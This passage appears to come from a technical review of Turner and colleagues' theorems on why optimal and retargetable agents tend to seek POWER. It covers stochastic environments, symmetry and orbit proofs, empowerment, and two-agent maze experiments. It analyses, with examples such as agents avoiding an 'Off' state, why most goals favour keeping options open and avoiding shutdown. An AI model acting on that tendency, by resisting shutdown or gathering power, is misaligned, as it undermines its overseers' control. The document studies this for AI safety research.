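The equivalence gives optimality probabilities without any new calculation. In the Stop/Continue environment with deterministic moves, *Continue* was optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/6 under uniform reward. If we add restarts with ε = 0.2, an agent with γ = 0.9 chooses as if its discount rate were 0.72, and the probability falls from 0.65 to 0.62. As γ approaches 1, the effective discount rate approaches only 0.8, so the probability approaches 0.633 instead of 2/3. In an environment where some action becomes less likely to be optimal as patience grows, restarts would make that action more likely to be optimal.

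Restarts also can't create a tendency in greedy agents if there was none before, because when γ is close to 0, so is γ(1 − ε). State values do change, however, and so does POWER.

In a well-known version of this idea, the agent leaves the environment for good instead of restarting. If an agent survives each step with probability γ, it collects a reward k steps away with probability γᵏ. Its expected undiscounted total reward therefore equals the discounted reward of an agent that never dies. According to the review of *Markov decision processes on Borel spaces with total cost and random horizon*, Puterman's 1994 textbook proves that one can treat a discounted problem as one that ends at a random time. The course notes *Infinite horizon MDPs* use the example of a machine that breaks down with probability p each day, which gives a discount factor of 1 − p. Rathnam and colleagues cite Sutton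 and Barto's textbook for the same interpretation.

Leaving for good is worth zero and restarting is worth v, but the agent's earlier choices don't affect what it gets after either one. This is also why the risk must be the same everywhere. The equivalence therefore doesn't cover the accident on the way to H in the Stop/Continue environment, because only *Continue* carried that risk. Rathnam and colleagues consider another modification, in which the agent takes a random action with probability ε. The value of a random action depends on the state, since some states offer better actions than others. The modification therefore works like a bonus for being in particular states and can change which states the agent tries to reach.

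### Certainty against delay

Randomness also introduces a new reason for an agent's optimal policy to change as the agent becomes more patient. If a goal gives a reward of 1 at a single state and 0 everywhere else, an agent in a deterministic environment can do no better than take a shortest path to that state, whatever its γ. Turner proves that such a goal never has an optimal policy shift in a deterministic environment.

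His Figure F.23 gives a counterexample for stochastic environments. From s₁, a risky action leads to the rewarding state s₃ with probability 1/2 and otherwise to s₄, a dead end. A detour through s₂ takes one step longer but always reaches s₃. If s₃ is terminal, the risky action has value half of γ/(1 − γ) and the detour has value γ²/(1 − γ). The agent therefore prefers the risky action when γ < 1/2, prefers the detour when γ > 1/2, and is indifferent when γ = 1/2. More generally, reaching s₃ now with probability p has the same value as reaching it for certain k steps later when γᵏ = p.

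The shift in this goal doesn't produce a tendency across random goals. With s₃ and s₄ terminal, the gamble is worth (r₃ + r₄)/2 per step and the detour is worth (1 − γ)r₂ + γr₃. Uniform rewards are symmetric, so Gallow's result about pairs of options applies, and each action is optimal with probability 1/2 at every γ. As γ rises, the optimal action changes from the gamble to the detour for the same share of goals as it changes from the detour to the gamble.

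In another of Turner's examples, the agent can go directly to terminal state A or B, or it can pass through H, where a fair coin flip determines which of the two it reaches. The detour is not dominated, because the reward at H may make it worthwhile. But in the long run the detour gives only the average of A and B, and the agent could have gone directly to the better one. Turner points out that the detour's optimality probability is therefore zero in the patient limit.

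Under uniform reward we can follow the whole decline. The detour is optimal only if H has the highest of the three rewards, which happens for a third of goals. Its lead over the better of A and B must also be large enough to make up for the risk of ending in the worse one. These conditions give a probability of

2(1 − γ)/(3(2 − γ)),

which is 1/3 at γ = 0, about 0.22 at γ = 0.5 and about 0.06 at γ = 0.9. If the agent could choose between A and B at H, the detour would be optimal whenever H had the highest reward, and the probability would be 1/3 at every γ. A very patient agent avoids H only because a coin makes the choice there.

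For deterministic environments, Turner gives an exact condition for when some goal's optimal action at a state can change with γ, and it depends only on which states lead to which. He conjectures that a characterisation also exists for stochastic environments (Conjecture F.138), but it would have to use the transition probabilities too. Suppose two actions can each lead to the same two states, and each of those states leads to its own terminal state. If both actions have the same transition probabilities, they are interchangeable, and no goal's optimal action shifts from one to the other. If the probabilities differ, the optimal action does shift with γ for some goals, even though the possible transitions are the same.

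### Small changes in the odds

Turner conjectures that optimality probability and POWER change "continuously" (his quotation marks) with the transition probabilities (Conjecture F.122), but he doesn't specify for which discount rates. The conjecture bears on whether a nearly deterministic environment always has nearly the same tendencies as the deterministic one it resembles.

For γ strictly between 0 and 1, most of this follows from a short argument. For any fixed goal, the values of the actions change continuously with the probabilities, so an action that is strictly better than another stays better after a small enough change. An arbitrarily small change could switch the optimal action only for a goal under which two actions tie, and under a continuous X such ties have probability zero if the actions lead to different lotteries. POWER also changes continuously when rewards are bounded,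 since it is an average of optimal values.

But optimality probability can jump when two actions become identical, as it did in the Stop/Continue environment once *Continue* was certain to lead to O.

The patient limit is a more serious exception. Suppose the agent must choose between terminal states O and A, so that each choice is optimal with probability 1/2. Now suppose O is changed so that at each step the agent has a small probability δ of escaping to a state where it can choose among ten other terminal states. However small δ is, the agent will eventually escape, and in the patient limit the time it spent at O no longer counts. It therefore compares A with the best of the ten states. The probability that choosing O is optimal jumps from 1/2 at δ = 0 to 10/11 at any δ above 0, and POWER at O makes the same jump under uniform reward. At a fixed γ below 1 there is no such jump, but the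 closer γ is to 1, the smaller the chance of escape needed to make choosing O optimal for most goals.

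## Symmetry proofs that cover both kinds of environment

Most of the probabilities worked out so far come from an integral over one particular reward distribution, which is impractical to do by hand in all but small environments. Turner and colleagues avoid these integrals by pairing goals, so they can compare two actions without working out how common either choice is. If each goal that favours one action has a partner that favours a second action, and no two goals share a partner, then the first action can't be the more common choice. The argument works at every discount rate, and also when actions have random outcomes, as long as the outcome probabilities match exactly.

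### Pairing the goals

Suppose an agent is choosing between two actions, a and a′, each of which makes certain visit distributions available. A swap exchanges some states in pairs and leaves the rest in place. If a single swap turns every visit distribution available after a′ into one available after a, and does so at every γ, then the options after a contain a copy of the options after a′. There may also be options after a outside the copy.

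Take any goal under which a′ is strictly better than a, and apply the same swap to its rewards. Call the result the goal's twin. If the swap exchanges states O and P, for example, the twin gives P the reward that the original goal gave O, and O the reward that it gave P. Write best(a, goal) for the highest value available after a. Then

best(a′, twin) ≤ best(a, goal) < best(a′, goal) ≤ best(a, twin).

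The strict inequality in the middle is the assumption. The one on the right holds because the best plan after a′ has a copy after a, and relabelling the states and rewards together doesn't change a plan's value, so the copy is worth as much under the twin as the plan is under the original goal. The one on the left follows from the same argument applied to the twin, since making the swap twice restores the original goal. So a is strictly better than a′ under the twin.

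Random transitions and the discount factor affect the symmetry argument only through the visit distributions. The argument still works if a coin toss follows a′, as long as a matching coin toss follows a.

This argument has a gap, though, because an action is optimal only if it does at least as well as every other action, and the swap might change the value of a third action. Turner and colleagues close the gap with an extra condition in their Proposition 6.9.

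### Proposition 6.9 and its example

Their example is deterministic and has eight states. From Start, *up* leads to a terminal state Off, *left* leads to L, and *right* leads to R. From L the agent goes to L1 or L2. At L1 it can stay or cross to L2, but from L2 it can only go to L1. The right-hand side has the same layout, with R, R1 and R2, except that the agent can also stay at R2.

After *left*, the agent has four plans. It can go to L1 and stay, go to L2 and then settle at L1, or alternate between the two, starting from either. After *right*, it has six plans. Four are the counterparts of the plans on the left, and the other two are to go straight to R2 and stay, or to go to R1 first and then settle at R2. The swap exchanges L with R, L1 with R1, and L2 with R2, and leaves Start and Off unchanged. It turns the four plans on the left into their counterparts on the right, so the options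 after *right* contain a copy of the options after *left*.

Given a copy, the proposition has two conclusions, each with its own condition. The first is that a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′, at every γ from 0 to 1 and "for most" reward distributions (defined precisely below). This requires that the agent can reach the states behind a or a′ only by taking one of those two actions at the present state, or an action with identical transition probabilities. The second is that, again for most distributions, a leads on average to states with at least as much POWER as a′ does. This requires that the agent cannot return to the present state after taking a′. The example meets both conditions.

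Without the condition on third actions, the proposition would wrongly imply that the two actions with certain outcomes in Turner's three-action example are equally likely to be optimal. The condition excludes this example because the third action, the coin toss, can also lead to s₃, the state that one of those two actions leads to.

The proposition has a stronger form for γ strictly between 0 and 1. If at least one option after a lies outside the copy and is not dominated, then it is not also true that a′ is at least as likely as a for most distributions. Going straight to R2 and staying there is such an option, because it is uniquely best for a goal that rewards only R2. Stopping at R1 on the way is dominated, because an agent that prefers R2 should go there directly and one that prefers R1 should stay at R1.

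With the extra option, some goals and their twins both favour *right*. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a goal gives a reward of 1 at R2, 0.8 at L2 and 0 elsewhere. If we leave out the factor common to all plans, going right is worth 8.1 and going left 3.4. The twin gives 0.8 at R2 and 1 at L2, but going right is still worth more, 6.5 against 4.3, because the agent can collect the reward at R2 at every step and the reward at L2 only every other step.

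### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

A goal's twin assigns the same rewards to different states. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions we can make from it by permuting which state gets which reward. With eight states and eight different rewards, an orbit has 40,320 members. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, which is the set of distributions we get by applying the same permutations.

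Turner and colleagues define "most" by counting within orbits. One quantity is at least as large as another for most distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many members make the first larger as make it smaller. They compare this to a vote in which members that produce a tie abstain.

The definition is satisfied even if *left* and *right* are optimal for equally many goals in an orbit. In the eight-state example, the goals that give a reward of 1 at a single state and 0 elsewhere form an orbit of eight. *Left* is optimal for three of them, *right* for three and *up* for one, while every action is optimal for the goal that rewards Start, so *left* and *right* tie. In some other orbits *right* is optimal for more goals than *left*, and the proposition guarantees that it is never optimal for fewer.

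The argument is much simpler for IID reward, because permuting the states leaves an IID distribution unchanged, so its orbit has exactly one member. With only one member to count, the "most" statement becomes a plain inequality, in which the optimality probability of a is at least that of a′ at every γ. The proof also shows that the inequality is strict for every bounded, continuous X when γ is strictly between 0 and 1, provided there is an extra option of the kind just described.

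This holds for any shape of X, so when there is a copy, changing X cannot cause the reversals seen when a coin toss competed with a single certain outcome.

When reward is not IID, the result says much less about any particular case. If we know that an agent's goal rewards only L1, we know that it will go left, and Proposition 6.9 does not contradict this. It implies only that at least as many rearrangements of that goal send the agent right. (Whether rearrangements are a fair way to count goals is a matter of dispute.)

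The comparisons are also pairwise. Turner and colleagues point out in a footnote about POWER that one majority of an orbit may rank state A below state B, and another may rank B below C, without any majority agreeing on the whole ranking. This is possible because the two majorities can consist of different reward distributions. It can't happen under IID reward, where the orbit contains only one distribution.

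Even under IID reward, the action most likely to be optimal can be optimal for less than half of goals. In the eight-state example with uniform rewards, *right* is optimal for a very patient agent with probability 113/240, or about 0.47, against 0.29 for *left* and 0.24 for *up*. (These figures, and those for the slipping actions below, are original calculations.) The highest probability can be lower still. Suppose there are four actions, three of which lead to one terminal state each, while the fourth leads to a state where the agent can stay or move on to another terminal state. The agent can then end up in five places, two of which it reaches through the fourth action. A very patient agent is twice as likely to take that action as any other, but it does so for only 2/5 of goals.

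### When there is no exact copy

The condition is sufficient for a tendency but not necessary. In the Stop/Continue environment, no relabelling can turn staying at O forever into visiting H and then A or B, so there is no copy. Yet *Continue* is optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/6 under uniform reward. The single step at H rules out a copy. That step no longer counts in the patient limit, for which Turner and colleagues prove a separate theorem (Theorem 6.13). It looks for copies among RSDs, the long-run shares of time an agent spends in each state, so staying at A for ever counts as a copy of staying at O.

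Letting the agent also stay at H supplies the copy, because swapping O and H then turns the only option after *Stop* into an option after *Continue*. The probability of *Continue* rises to 1/2 + γ/4 under uniform reward, and it can't fall below one half under any continuous X. This lower bound also holds if a coin decides between A and B once the agent leaves H. Without the option to stay, the same coin brought the probability down to 0.47 under F(x) = x².

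For a copy to exist in a stochastic environment, the swap must turn the probability distribution over next states after a′ into the distribution after a, so the two must contain the same probabilities, attached to different states. A greedy agent with IID reward is then equally likely to choose either action, so the proposition can't establish the tendencies that chance creates in greedy agents. It can establish tendencies that come from having more options later, in environments where these probabilities match.

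An example with two actions that sometimes slip shows how exact the match has to be. *Left* leads to a terminal state O with probability 0.90 and slips into another terminal state, O′, with probability 0.10. *Right* leads to P with probability 0.90 and slips into a terminal state P′ with probability 0.10. At P, the agent can stay or move on to a terminal state Q. Swapping O with P and O′ with P′ shows that the options after *right* contain a copy of those after *left*. *Right* is therefore at least as likely as *left* to be optimal, at every γ and for every X.

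If *right* instead slips with probability 0.11, there is no longer a copy, because no rearrangement of 0.90 and 0.10 gives 0.89 and 0.11, so the proposition doesn't apply. But for a very patient agent with uniform rewards, the probability that *right* is optimal only falls from about 0.666 to about 0.664. We would expect a small change from the earlier continuity argument, but that argument doesn't give a general figure for how much irregularity would eliminate a tendency.

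Without the copy, *right* is no longer guaranteed to be favoured by at least as many reward assignments as *left*. If Q is removed, each action is just a lottery over two terminal states, and the rewards 0, 9, 10 and 11 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. When both slip rates are 0.10, 11 assignments favour *left*, 11 favour *right* and two are ties. In one of the ties, O has 11, O′ has 0, P has 10 and P′ has 9, and both actions are worth 9.9. Raising the slip rate of *right* to 0.11 lowers its value to 9.89. The same change also breaks the other tie in favour of *left*, so 13 assignments now favour *left* and 11 favour *right*.

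Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries that Proposition 6.9 needs as "hard-to-satisfy", and they note that irregular stochasticity can also make the conditions of Theorem 6.13 hard to meet. They leave "almost similar" sets of options to future work. Exact copies may be common in a game with a regular map and reliable controls, but if transition probabilities are estimated from data, two actions would almost never have exactly the same odds.

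### From one copy to several

Turner had described the basic argument in a 2020 post, *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*. His earlier theorems covered deterministic environments at extreme discount rates and established little about the rates in between. In the post's example, an agent chooses between red, blue and green gems, and the blue gem gives access to every option that the red ones do, plus others. Blue is therefore more likely than red to be optimal at any discount rate γ strictly between 0 and 1.

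Unlike the earlier work, the post's new results do not assume full patience or determinism. Turner reports that he had already updated the paper to handle stochastic environments and that the symmetry argument extends to them easily. The results still assume that the agent is optimal and that the environment is finite and fully observable. The post originally included proof sketches for rewards that are not IID, but Turner later removed them, explaining that the actual theorems looked different from what he had thought. The orbit results of 2021 cover such rewards.

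The post also claims that if the symmetry occurs twice, the agent is at least twice as likely to take the favoured action. The 2021 paper still treated a version of this as an open question, asking whether a theorem that holds through a million different swaps implies a stronger tendency than one that holds through a single swap.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove that if a set B contains n copies of a set A that don't interfere with one another, then in every orbit the goals that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1. B contains n such copies if there are n swaps, each of which turns A into a different part of B and leaves the other copies as they are. Applying the swaps to a goal that favours A gives n goals that favour B, and no two goals that favour A give the same one. With ties included, B is at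 least as good as A for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit.

In the eight-state example, an agent can stay forever in four states: Off, L1, R1 and R2. For a very patient agent, the last three provide three copies of the option of ending up at Off. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that avoiding Off is optimal for at least three quarters of every orbit. Under uniform IID reward, the share is about 0.765, slightly above the bound because the agent can also alternate between L1 and L2, which is sometimes better than staying in any one state.

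Like the one-copy result, the bound requires the probabilities to match. In the Stop/Continue environment, A and B provide two copies of O in the patient limit, so *Continue* is optimal for at least 2/3 of goals. If *Stop* leads to a coin toss instead, there is no copy, and the probability that *Continue* is optimal can fall below 2/3, to about 0.615 in one case.

Counting only whole copies also makes the bound coarse. If A offers two certain outcomes and B offers three others, B has room for only one complete copy of A at a time, so the theorem guarantees a ratio of no more than 1 to 1. Under continuous IID reward the ratio is 3 to 2, because each of the five outcomes is equally likely to be the best. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that fractional ratios of this kind hold for orbits in general, but have no proof.

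### Agents that don't optimise

The main purpose of the 2022 paper is to drop the assumption that the agent is optimal, an extension Turner also includes in his thesis. The paper replaces visit distributions with outcome lotteries, which assign each possible outcome a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. An outcome can be a state, a whole trajectory or a physical object. Multiplying a visit distribution by 1 − γ gives an outcome lottery. A lottery's expected utility is again a weighted sum of values, so chance enters in the same way as before.

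To illustrate, Turner and Tadepalli take three outcomes that the agent can bring about with certainty, put one in A and two in B, and assign them the utilities 10, 5 and 0 in each of the six possible orders. They compare four rules for choosing an outcome, including those of a Boltzmann agent and a satisficer. A Boltzmann agent picks an outcome at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with the outcome's utility. A satisficer picks at random among outcomes that are good enough, here those with a utility of at least 3.

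| Rule | Orders that favour B | Ties | Orders that favour A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose the lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Boltzmann (temperature 1) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisficer (threshold 3) | 2 | 4 | 0 |

An agent that minimises utility has the same tendency as one that maximises it, because minimising a utility function is the same as maximising its negative, and the worst of the three outcomes is as likely as the best to be in the larger set. The satisficer is often indifferent, because two of the three outcomes always pass its threshold. It favours B only when the outcome in A is the one that fails.

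Turner and Tadepalli prove that the pairing argument works for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available lotteries. If we permute the outcomes and their utilities together, each lottery keeps its expected utility, so the rule is just as likely to choose it. This covers the rules in the table, as well as an agent that draws k options at random and takes the best, and one that picks at random from the top fraction of its options. However, these results require each swap to map the full set of available lotteries to itself. Slip rates of 0.10 and 0.11 break that condition too, so assuming a less than optimal agent doesn't make the symmetry easier to find.

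They call the underlying property retargetability. A decision rule has some parameter, such as a utility function, and it is retargetable from A to B if, whenever a setting of the parameter makes A more likely than B, some permutation of that setting makes B more likely than A. The parameter need not be a goal. In one of their examples, the rule takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number changes the choice from A to B, so the rule chooses B for five of the six numbers. A rule that always chooses A, whatever the parameter, is not retargetable and has no tendency towards B, however large B is.

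Whether a training process is retargetable depends on how capable it is. Turner and Tadepalli consider the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, with rewards that depend on how many keys, swords, torches and amulets the player is carrying at the end. The only item in the first room is a key. At least three times as many orderings of the item weights make a reward-maximising agent leave the room as make it stay. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm published in 2015, scores zero in this game. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never reaches the key, so it never gets any of the rewards and learns to stay in the first room whatever the weights are.

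## Measures of power and the simulations that compute them

Optimality probability depends only on which action is better for each goal, however small the margin. POWER, the average optimal value from a state without that state's own reward, depends on the margins and doesn't show how many goals they come from. To compare two actions, Turner and colleagues average the POWER of the states that each action may lead to, and the action with the higher average seeks more POWER. The two measures often agree, but chance can change either one and leave the other as it was. (Calculations below without a named source are original.)

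### The same choice under both measures

In the Stop/Continue environment with uniform rewards, O is terminal and has a POWER of 1/2. At H the agent can choose the better of A and B, so H has a POWER of 2/3 at every γ. The gap between the two actions is therefore 1/6.

If *Continue* sends the agent to O with probability p, the average POWER after continuing becomes (1 − p) × 2/3 + p × 1/2, and the gap shrinks to (1 − p)/6. The optimality probability of *Continue* stays at 1/2 + γ/6, as shown earlier.

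The table compares the measures for all the variants of this environment, with misfires and accidents at a probability of 0.2.

| Environment | POWER gap in favour of *Continue* | Optimality probability of *Continue*, γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every move certain | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| Choice at H misfires | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| *Continue* may land in O | 0.133 | 0.667 |
| *Continue* may land in D | 0.133 | 0.633 |
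| Fair coin toss behind *Stop* | 0.167 | 0.708 |

The POWER gap is the same whether the accident leads to O or to D, because both are terminal states with a POWER of 1/2, the average of a reward draw. Of the two accidents, only the one that leads to D changes the optimality probability. The coin toss that follows *Stop* also changes the optimality probability but not the gap, because each of its two outcomes has a POWER of 1/2, as O had.

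Chance can also lower POWER without creating a tendency toward any particular action. In the earlier example, three actions reached their own targets only 70% of the time, but each was still optimal for a third of goals. For a greedy agent, POWER is the expected reward of the best available lottery over next states (Turner, Lemma F.185). The missed targets reduce it from 0.75 to about 0.64.

### When most goals avoid the state with more POWER

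The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal policies tend to seek it. Turner and colleagues give a deterministic example with two actions, *N* and *NE*. In the patient limit under uniform reward, *N* leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and *NE* to one with POWER 2/3, yet *N* is optimal with probability 1/3 and *NE* with probability 2/3.

A small change to the Stop/Continue environment, allowing the agent at O to either stay or move to H, gives the same four numbers. From O it can now reach three final states (O, A and B), and the POWER of O rises from 1/2 to 2/3 + γ²/12. This exceeds the POWER of H at every γ above 0 and approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1.

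But the new option doesn't change the optimal first action for any goal. If r(O) is higher than W, the value per step of going to H, the agent stops and stays at O, as it did before. If r(O) is lower than W, going to H is better, and going by way of O would waste a step on a lower reward. *Continue* is therefore still optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/6, so the less POWER-seeking action is optimal for most goals at every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

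POWER and optimality probability can disagree because the stakes differ. When stopping is better, the agent gains r(O) − W at every step, which at γ = 0.99 adds up to a discounted total of 100 times that amount. When continuing is better, an agent that stopped by mistake can correct this at the next step, so it loses W − r(O) only once. POWER gives a lot of weight to the large gains of the minority of goals that favour stopping, while optimality probability counts every goal equally. Turner and colleagues describe this as the difference between a mean and a "median".

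They also describe a common situation in which the measures agree. Two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, and one set contains a copy of the other. In the patient limit, the action with the larger set then tends both to be optimal and to seek POWER. The detour through O does not fit this situation because A and B are available after either action.

### Delay, risk and patience

Greater patience can lower POWER. In the four-state example used to introduce MDPs, an agent at A could stay there or cross to B, and from B it could only return. Turner and colleagues calculate that under uniform reward the POWER of such a state is

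(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ),

which falls from 2/3 as γ approaches 0 to 7/12 as γ approaches 1. A greedy agent gets the better of two rewards at the next step, and that is all it cares about. A patient agent that prefers B can be there only every other step.

More often the effect of patience is to make delay cheap. If an agent must pass through ℓ states without any choice before it reaches a state s, Turner shows that its POWER under IID reward is

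(1 − γ^ℓ) E[X] + γ^ℓ POWER(s, γ).

E[X], the average of a single draw, is the lowest POWER possible under IID reward. At γ = 0.99, waiting ten steps removes only about 10% of the POWER that s has above this minimum.

Patience does not remove the loss of POWER caused by an irreversible risk. Suppose the agent's only action leads to H or O with equal probability. In the patient limit, the agent's POWER before it acts is 7/12, halfway between its POWER at H and at O, so half of H's advantage over O is still lost.

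Turner's Corollary F.178 shows that, at γ = 1, if an agent at state s can reach s′ with probability 1, then s has at least as much POWER as s′. The agent can go to s′ and then do whatever it would have done from there, and the reward it collects on the way doesn't affect the long-run average. The agent only has to be certain of reaching s′ eventually, so an action that works one time in a hundred is enough if failure leaves the agent where it was and it can keep trying.

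In a deterministic environment, an agent can reach with certainty any state that it can reach at all, so a fully patient agent can only keep or lose POWER by moving, and "seeking power" amounts to avoiding losses. In a stochastic environment, the agent can gain POWER by luck. Turner's counterexample to a stronger version of the corollary is a coin toss between a state with high POWER and one with low POWER. The state before the toss has the average POWER of the two, so an agent that wins the toss gains POWER.

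Chance similarly affects whether a state can have the highest possible POWER, which under IID reward equals the expected value of the largest of all the states' rewards. For γ strictly between 0 and 1, Turner proves that a state has this much POWER only if the agent can move from it to every state with certainty in one step and then stay there. At γ = 1, it is enough that the agent can reach every state with probability 1 and stay there, so unreliable moves do not lower POWER if the agent can repeat them.

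For discount rates below 1, Turner and colleagues have a bound. Suppose all rewards lie between b and c, and the agent can get from s to s′ and from s′ to s in one step with certainty. The POWER of the two states then differs by at most

(c − b)(1 − γ),

because an agent in the worse position can move to the better one at the cost of a single step. With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible difference is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

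A similar bound holds when the moves are unreliable. If each attempt to get from one state to the other succeeds with probability q, and a failure leaves the agent where it was, the difference is at most

(c − b)(1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − q)).

When half of the attempts fail, the new bound is about 0.18 at γ = 0.9 and 0.02 at γ = 0.99, nearly twice the original bound. It still goes to zero as γ approaches 1, for any q above 0.

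The same reasoning extends to whole environments. If the agent can get from any state to any other with positive probability, every state has the same POWER at γ = 1 (Proposition F.180). This holds in both deterministic and stochastic environments. The agent may need several attempts and detours, but since there is always a way back, it will eventually get where it wants to be.

Turner also claims that the ranking of states by POWER stops changing once γ is close enough to 1 (Proposition F.192). This would be convenient, since no single threshold works for the optimal actions of every goal. His proof limits how steeply POWER can change with γ and infers that the difference in POWER between two states changes sign only finitely often. That doesn't follow, because a function can obey such a limit and still oscillate around zero infinitely many times. The ranking may well stop changing anyway,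 and a claim that Turner lists as a conjecture (F.193) would complete the proof.

### Equal POWER and unequal actions

Restarts show how much the two measures can differ. Suppose that at every step in the original Stop/Continue environment, the agent has a 0.2 probability of jumping to one of the five states, each equally likely. The agent can now get from any state to any other, so by Turner's proposition all five have the same POWER at γ = 1. But the optimal policies are the same as without restarts at a discount rate of 0.8γ, so the optimality probability of *Continue* is 1/2 + 0.8γ/6.

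For a restart probability of ε, the POWER of H minus that of O is

(1 − ε)(1 − γ)/(6(1 − γ(1 − ε))).

With ε = 0.2, this gives the following figures.

| γ | POWER of H minus POWER of O | Optimality probability of *Continue* |
|---|---|---|
| γ → 0 | 0.133 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.567 |
| 0.9 | 0.048 | 0.620 |
| 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.632 |
| γ → 1 | 0 | 0.633 |

As the agent becomes more patient, the difference in POWER disappears while the tendency to continue gets stronger. An agent at H is better off on average than one at O, but only until the next restart, which comes after five steps on average. A few steps make no difference to an average over an endless future, so the two positions are equally good in the limit. The policy still matters because the agent keeps returning to Start and facing the same choice.

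So finding that all positions have equal POWER doesn't show that agents with random goals have no tendencies.

### Empowerment

Empowerment is an older measure of an agent's control that doesn't use rewards. Turner and colleagues take it from a 2014 survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani. It is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the state it observes n steps later. If we think of the actions as a message the agent sends, and the later state as the message that arrives, empowerment is the capacity of the channel, or the most information, in bits, that the agent could get through it.

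In a deterministic environment, n-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. In the Stop/Continue environment, O has a one-step empowerment of zero. H has one bit because the agent can choose between two states.

Noise reduces the capacity. If the choice at H misfires with probability 0.2, the standard formula for a channel that flips one bit gives about 0.28 bits, so H's advantage in empowerment over a terminal state falls by 72%. The POWER of H falls from 2/3 to 0.6, which reduces its advantage by only 40%. Both advantages vanish when the misfire probability is 1/2, as the tendency to continue did.

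Turner and colleagues have two objections to empowerment. The first is that the choice of n is arbitrary and unrelated to the agent's discount rate. Empowerment can depend heavily on this choice. If an agent at s can go to X or Y, and both lead straight back to s, its empowerment at s is one bit for odd n and zero for even n, so it does not converge as n grows. POWER does approach a limit as γ approaches 1.

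The second objection concerns choices at different times. Suppose an agent moves to one of two intermediate states and then to one of two terminal states. In one world the first choice determines the terminal state, and in another the agent chooses both states freely. Two states are reachable at every n in both worlds, so empowerment is always one bit. But the agent in the second world has more control, because it can reach the best intermediate state and the best terminal state even when the first world doesn't connect them. Under uniform reward, its POWER is 2/3, while that of the agent in the first world is about 0.62 at γ = 0.5.

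This second argument works against empowerment as usually defined, in terms of a single later state. Turner and colleagues concede that one could instead measure the information that the actions carry about the whole sequence of states, which would give the second agent two bits and the first agent one. They still prefer POWER for MDPs because it is defined in terms of optimal value. That is a reason to use it for studying reward-maximising agents, but it has a drawback: POWER, unlike empowerment, depends on the distribution of rewards. For example, a distribution that rewards only the shutdown state gives that state the highest POWER.

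In his thesis, Turner also conjectures a lower bound on POWER in terms of empowerment, for deterministic environments with a terminal state (Conjecture F.210). The derivation depends on another conjecture. Even if the bound holds, it would be of little use for patient agents. It weights the choice among states t steps away by (1 − γ)γ^(t−1), and all of these weights go to zero as γ approaches 1, which leaves only the average of a single draw.

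### Power for agents that don't know the best policy

The definition of POWER implies that a person buying a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some ticket they could choose will win. Turner and colleagues find this odd and propose a variant that replaces the optimal policy for each reward function with the policy the agent would actually follow, given what it knows.

In their example, an agent has an enormous number of actions, half of which lead left and half right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to one terminal state, another leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. In the patient limit under uniform reward, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2 at the start. Once it has learnt everything except the two rare actions, it can choose the best of three states, so its power is 3/4.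 With full knowledge it can choose the best of five, so its power is 5/6.

A difference in knowledge alone can also reverse which action seeks power. An agent that hasn't found the rare actions has more power on the left, where it can choose between two states, whereas an agent with full knowledge has more on the right. The environment is the same for both agents, and every move is deterministic.

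### Estimating both measures by sampling

In larger environments, one can estimate both measures by sampling n reward functions and solving the MDP for each. The POWER estimate is the average normalised value that the optimal policy achieves from the next state onwards. The estimate of an action's optimality probability is the share of samples in which that action is optimal.

Turner derives limits on the error from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent draws. For POWER, with rewards between b and c, the probability that the estimate is off by d or more is at most

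2 exp(−2nd²/(c − b)²).

The limit for optimality probability is the same except that it omits the division by (c − b)², and it holds even if rewards are unbounded. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, one needs 738 draws to be 95% sure of an error below 0.05, and about 18,400 for an error below 0.01.

These numbers don't depend on how many states the environment has or how stochastic it is. The computation needed to solve each MDP does grow with the environment, but at any fixed γ below 1 it grows at most polynomially in the numbers of states and actions.

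Small effects of chance are harder to detect. Raising one slip rate from 0.10 to 0.11 in an earlier example changed an optimality probability from about 0.666 to 0.664. Getting the error below 0.001 would take about 1.8 million draws in each environment under Hoeffding's inequality. It is more efficient to use the same reward functions in both environments and count only those whose optimal action changes.

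Turner and colleagues published code that calculates both measures for small deterministic MDPs. Gladstone AI, a company that had extended the definition of POWER to some environments with two agents, later released POWERplay, a set of Python tools for estimating POWER and reproducing the company's experiments.

### Two agents in a maze

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) reports experiments on a maze with 31 cells. With uniform IID rewards and a discount factor of γ = 0.01, a single agent has the most POWER at junctions, where it has the most adjacent cells. With a long horizon, POWER is highest in a smaller number of central cells.

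The second result is more about how cells rank than how much they differ in power. An agent in a maze can undo its moves, so by the bound above, neighbouring cells can differ by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99, and cells ten steps apart by at most 0.1. At γ = 1 they would all be equal. A heat map that always shows the highest value in yellow and the lowest in blue doesn't show how small these differences are.

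Most of the experiments have two agents, H for a human and A for an AI. They learn in turn:

1. H learns an optimal policy for each reward function drawn for it, while A moves at random.
2. H's policies are then frozen, and A learns an optimal policy against each of them, for reward functions of its own.
3. The POWER of each agent at a state is the average value that it gets from there when both follow the policies they have learnt.

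At first, A is a source of randomness in H's environment. A faces no such randomness from H, because H's frozen policies are deterministic. In the third step, H's policy is out of date, so H's POWER is measured without assuming optimal play.

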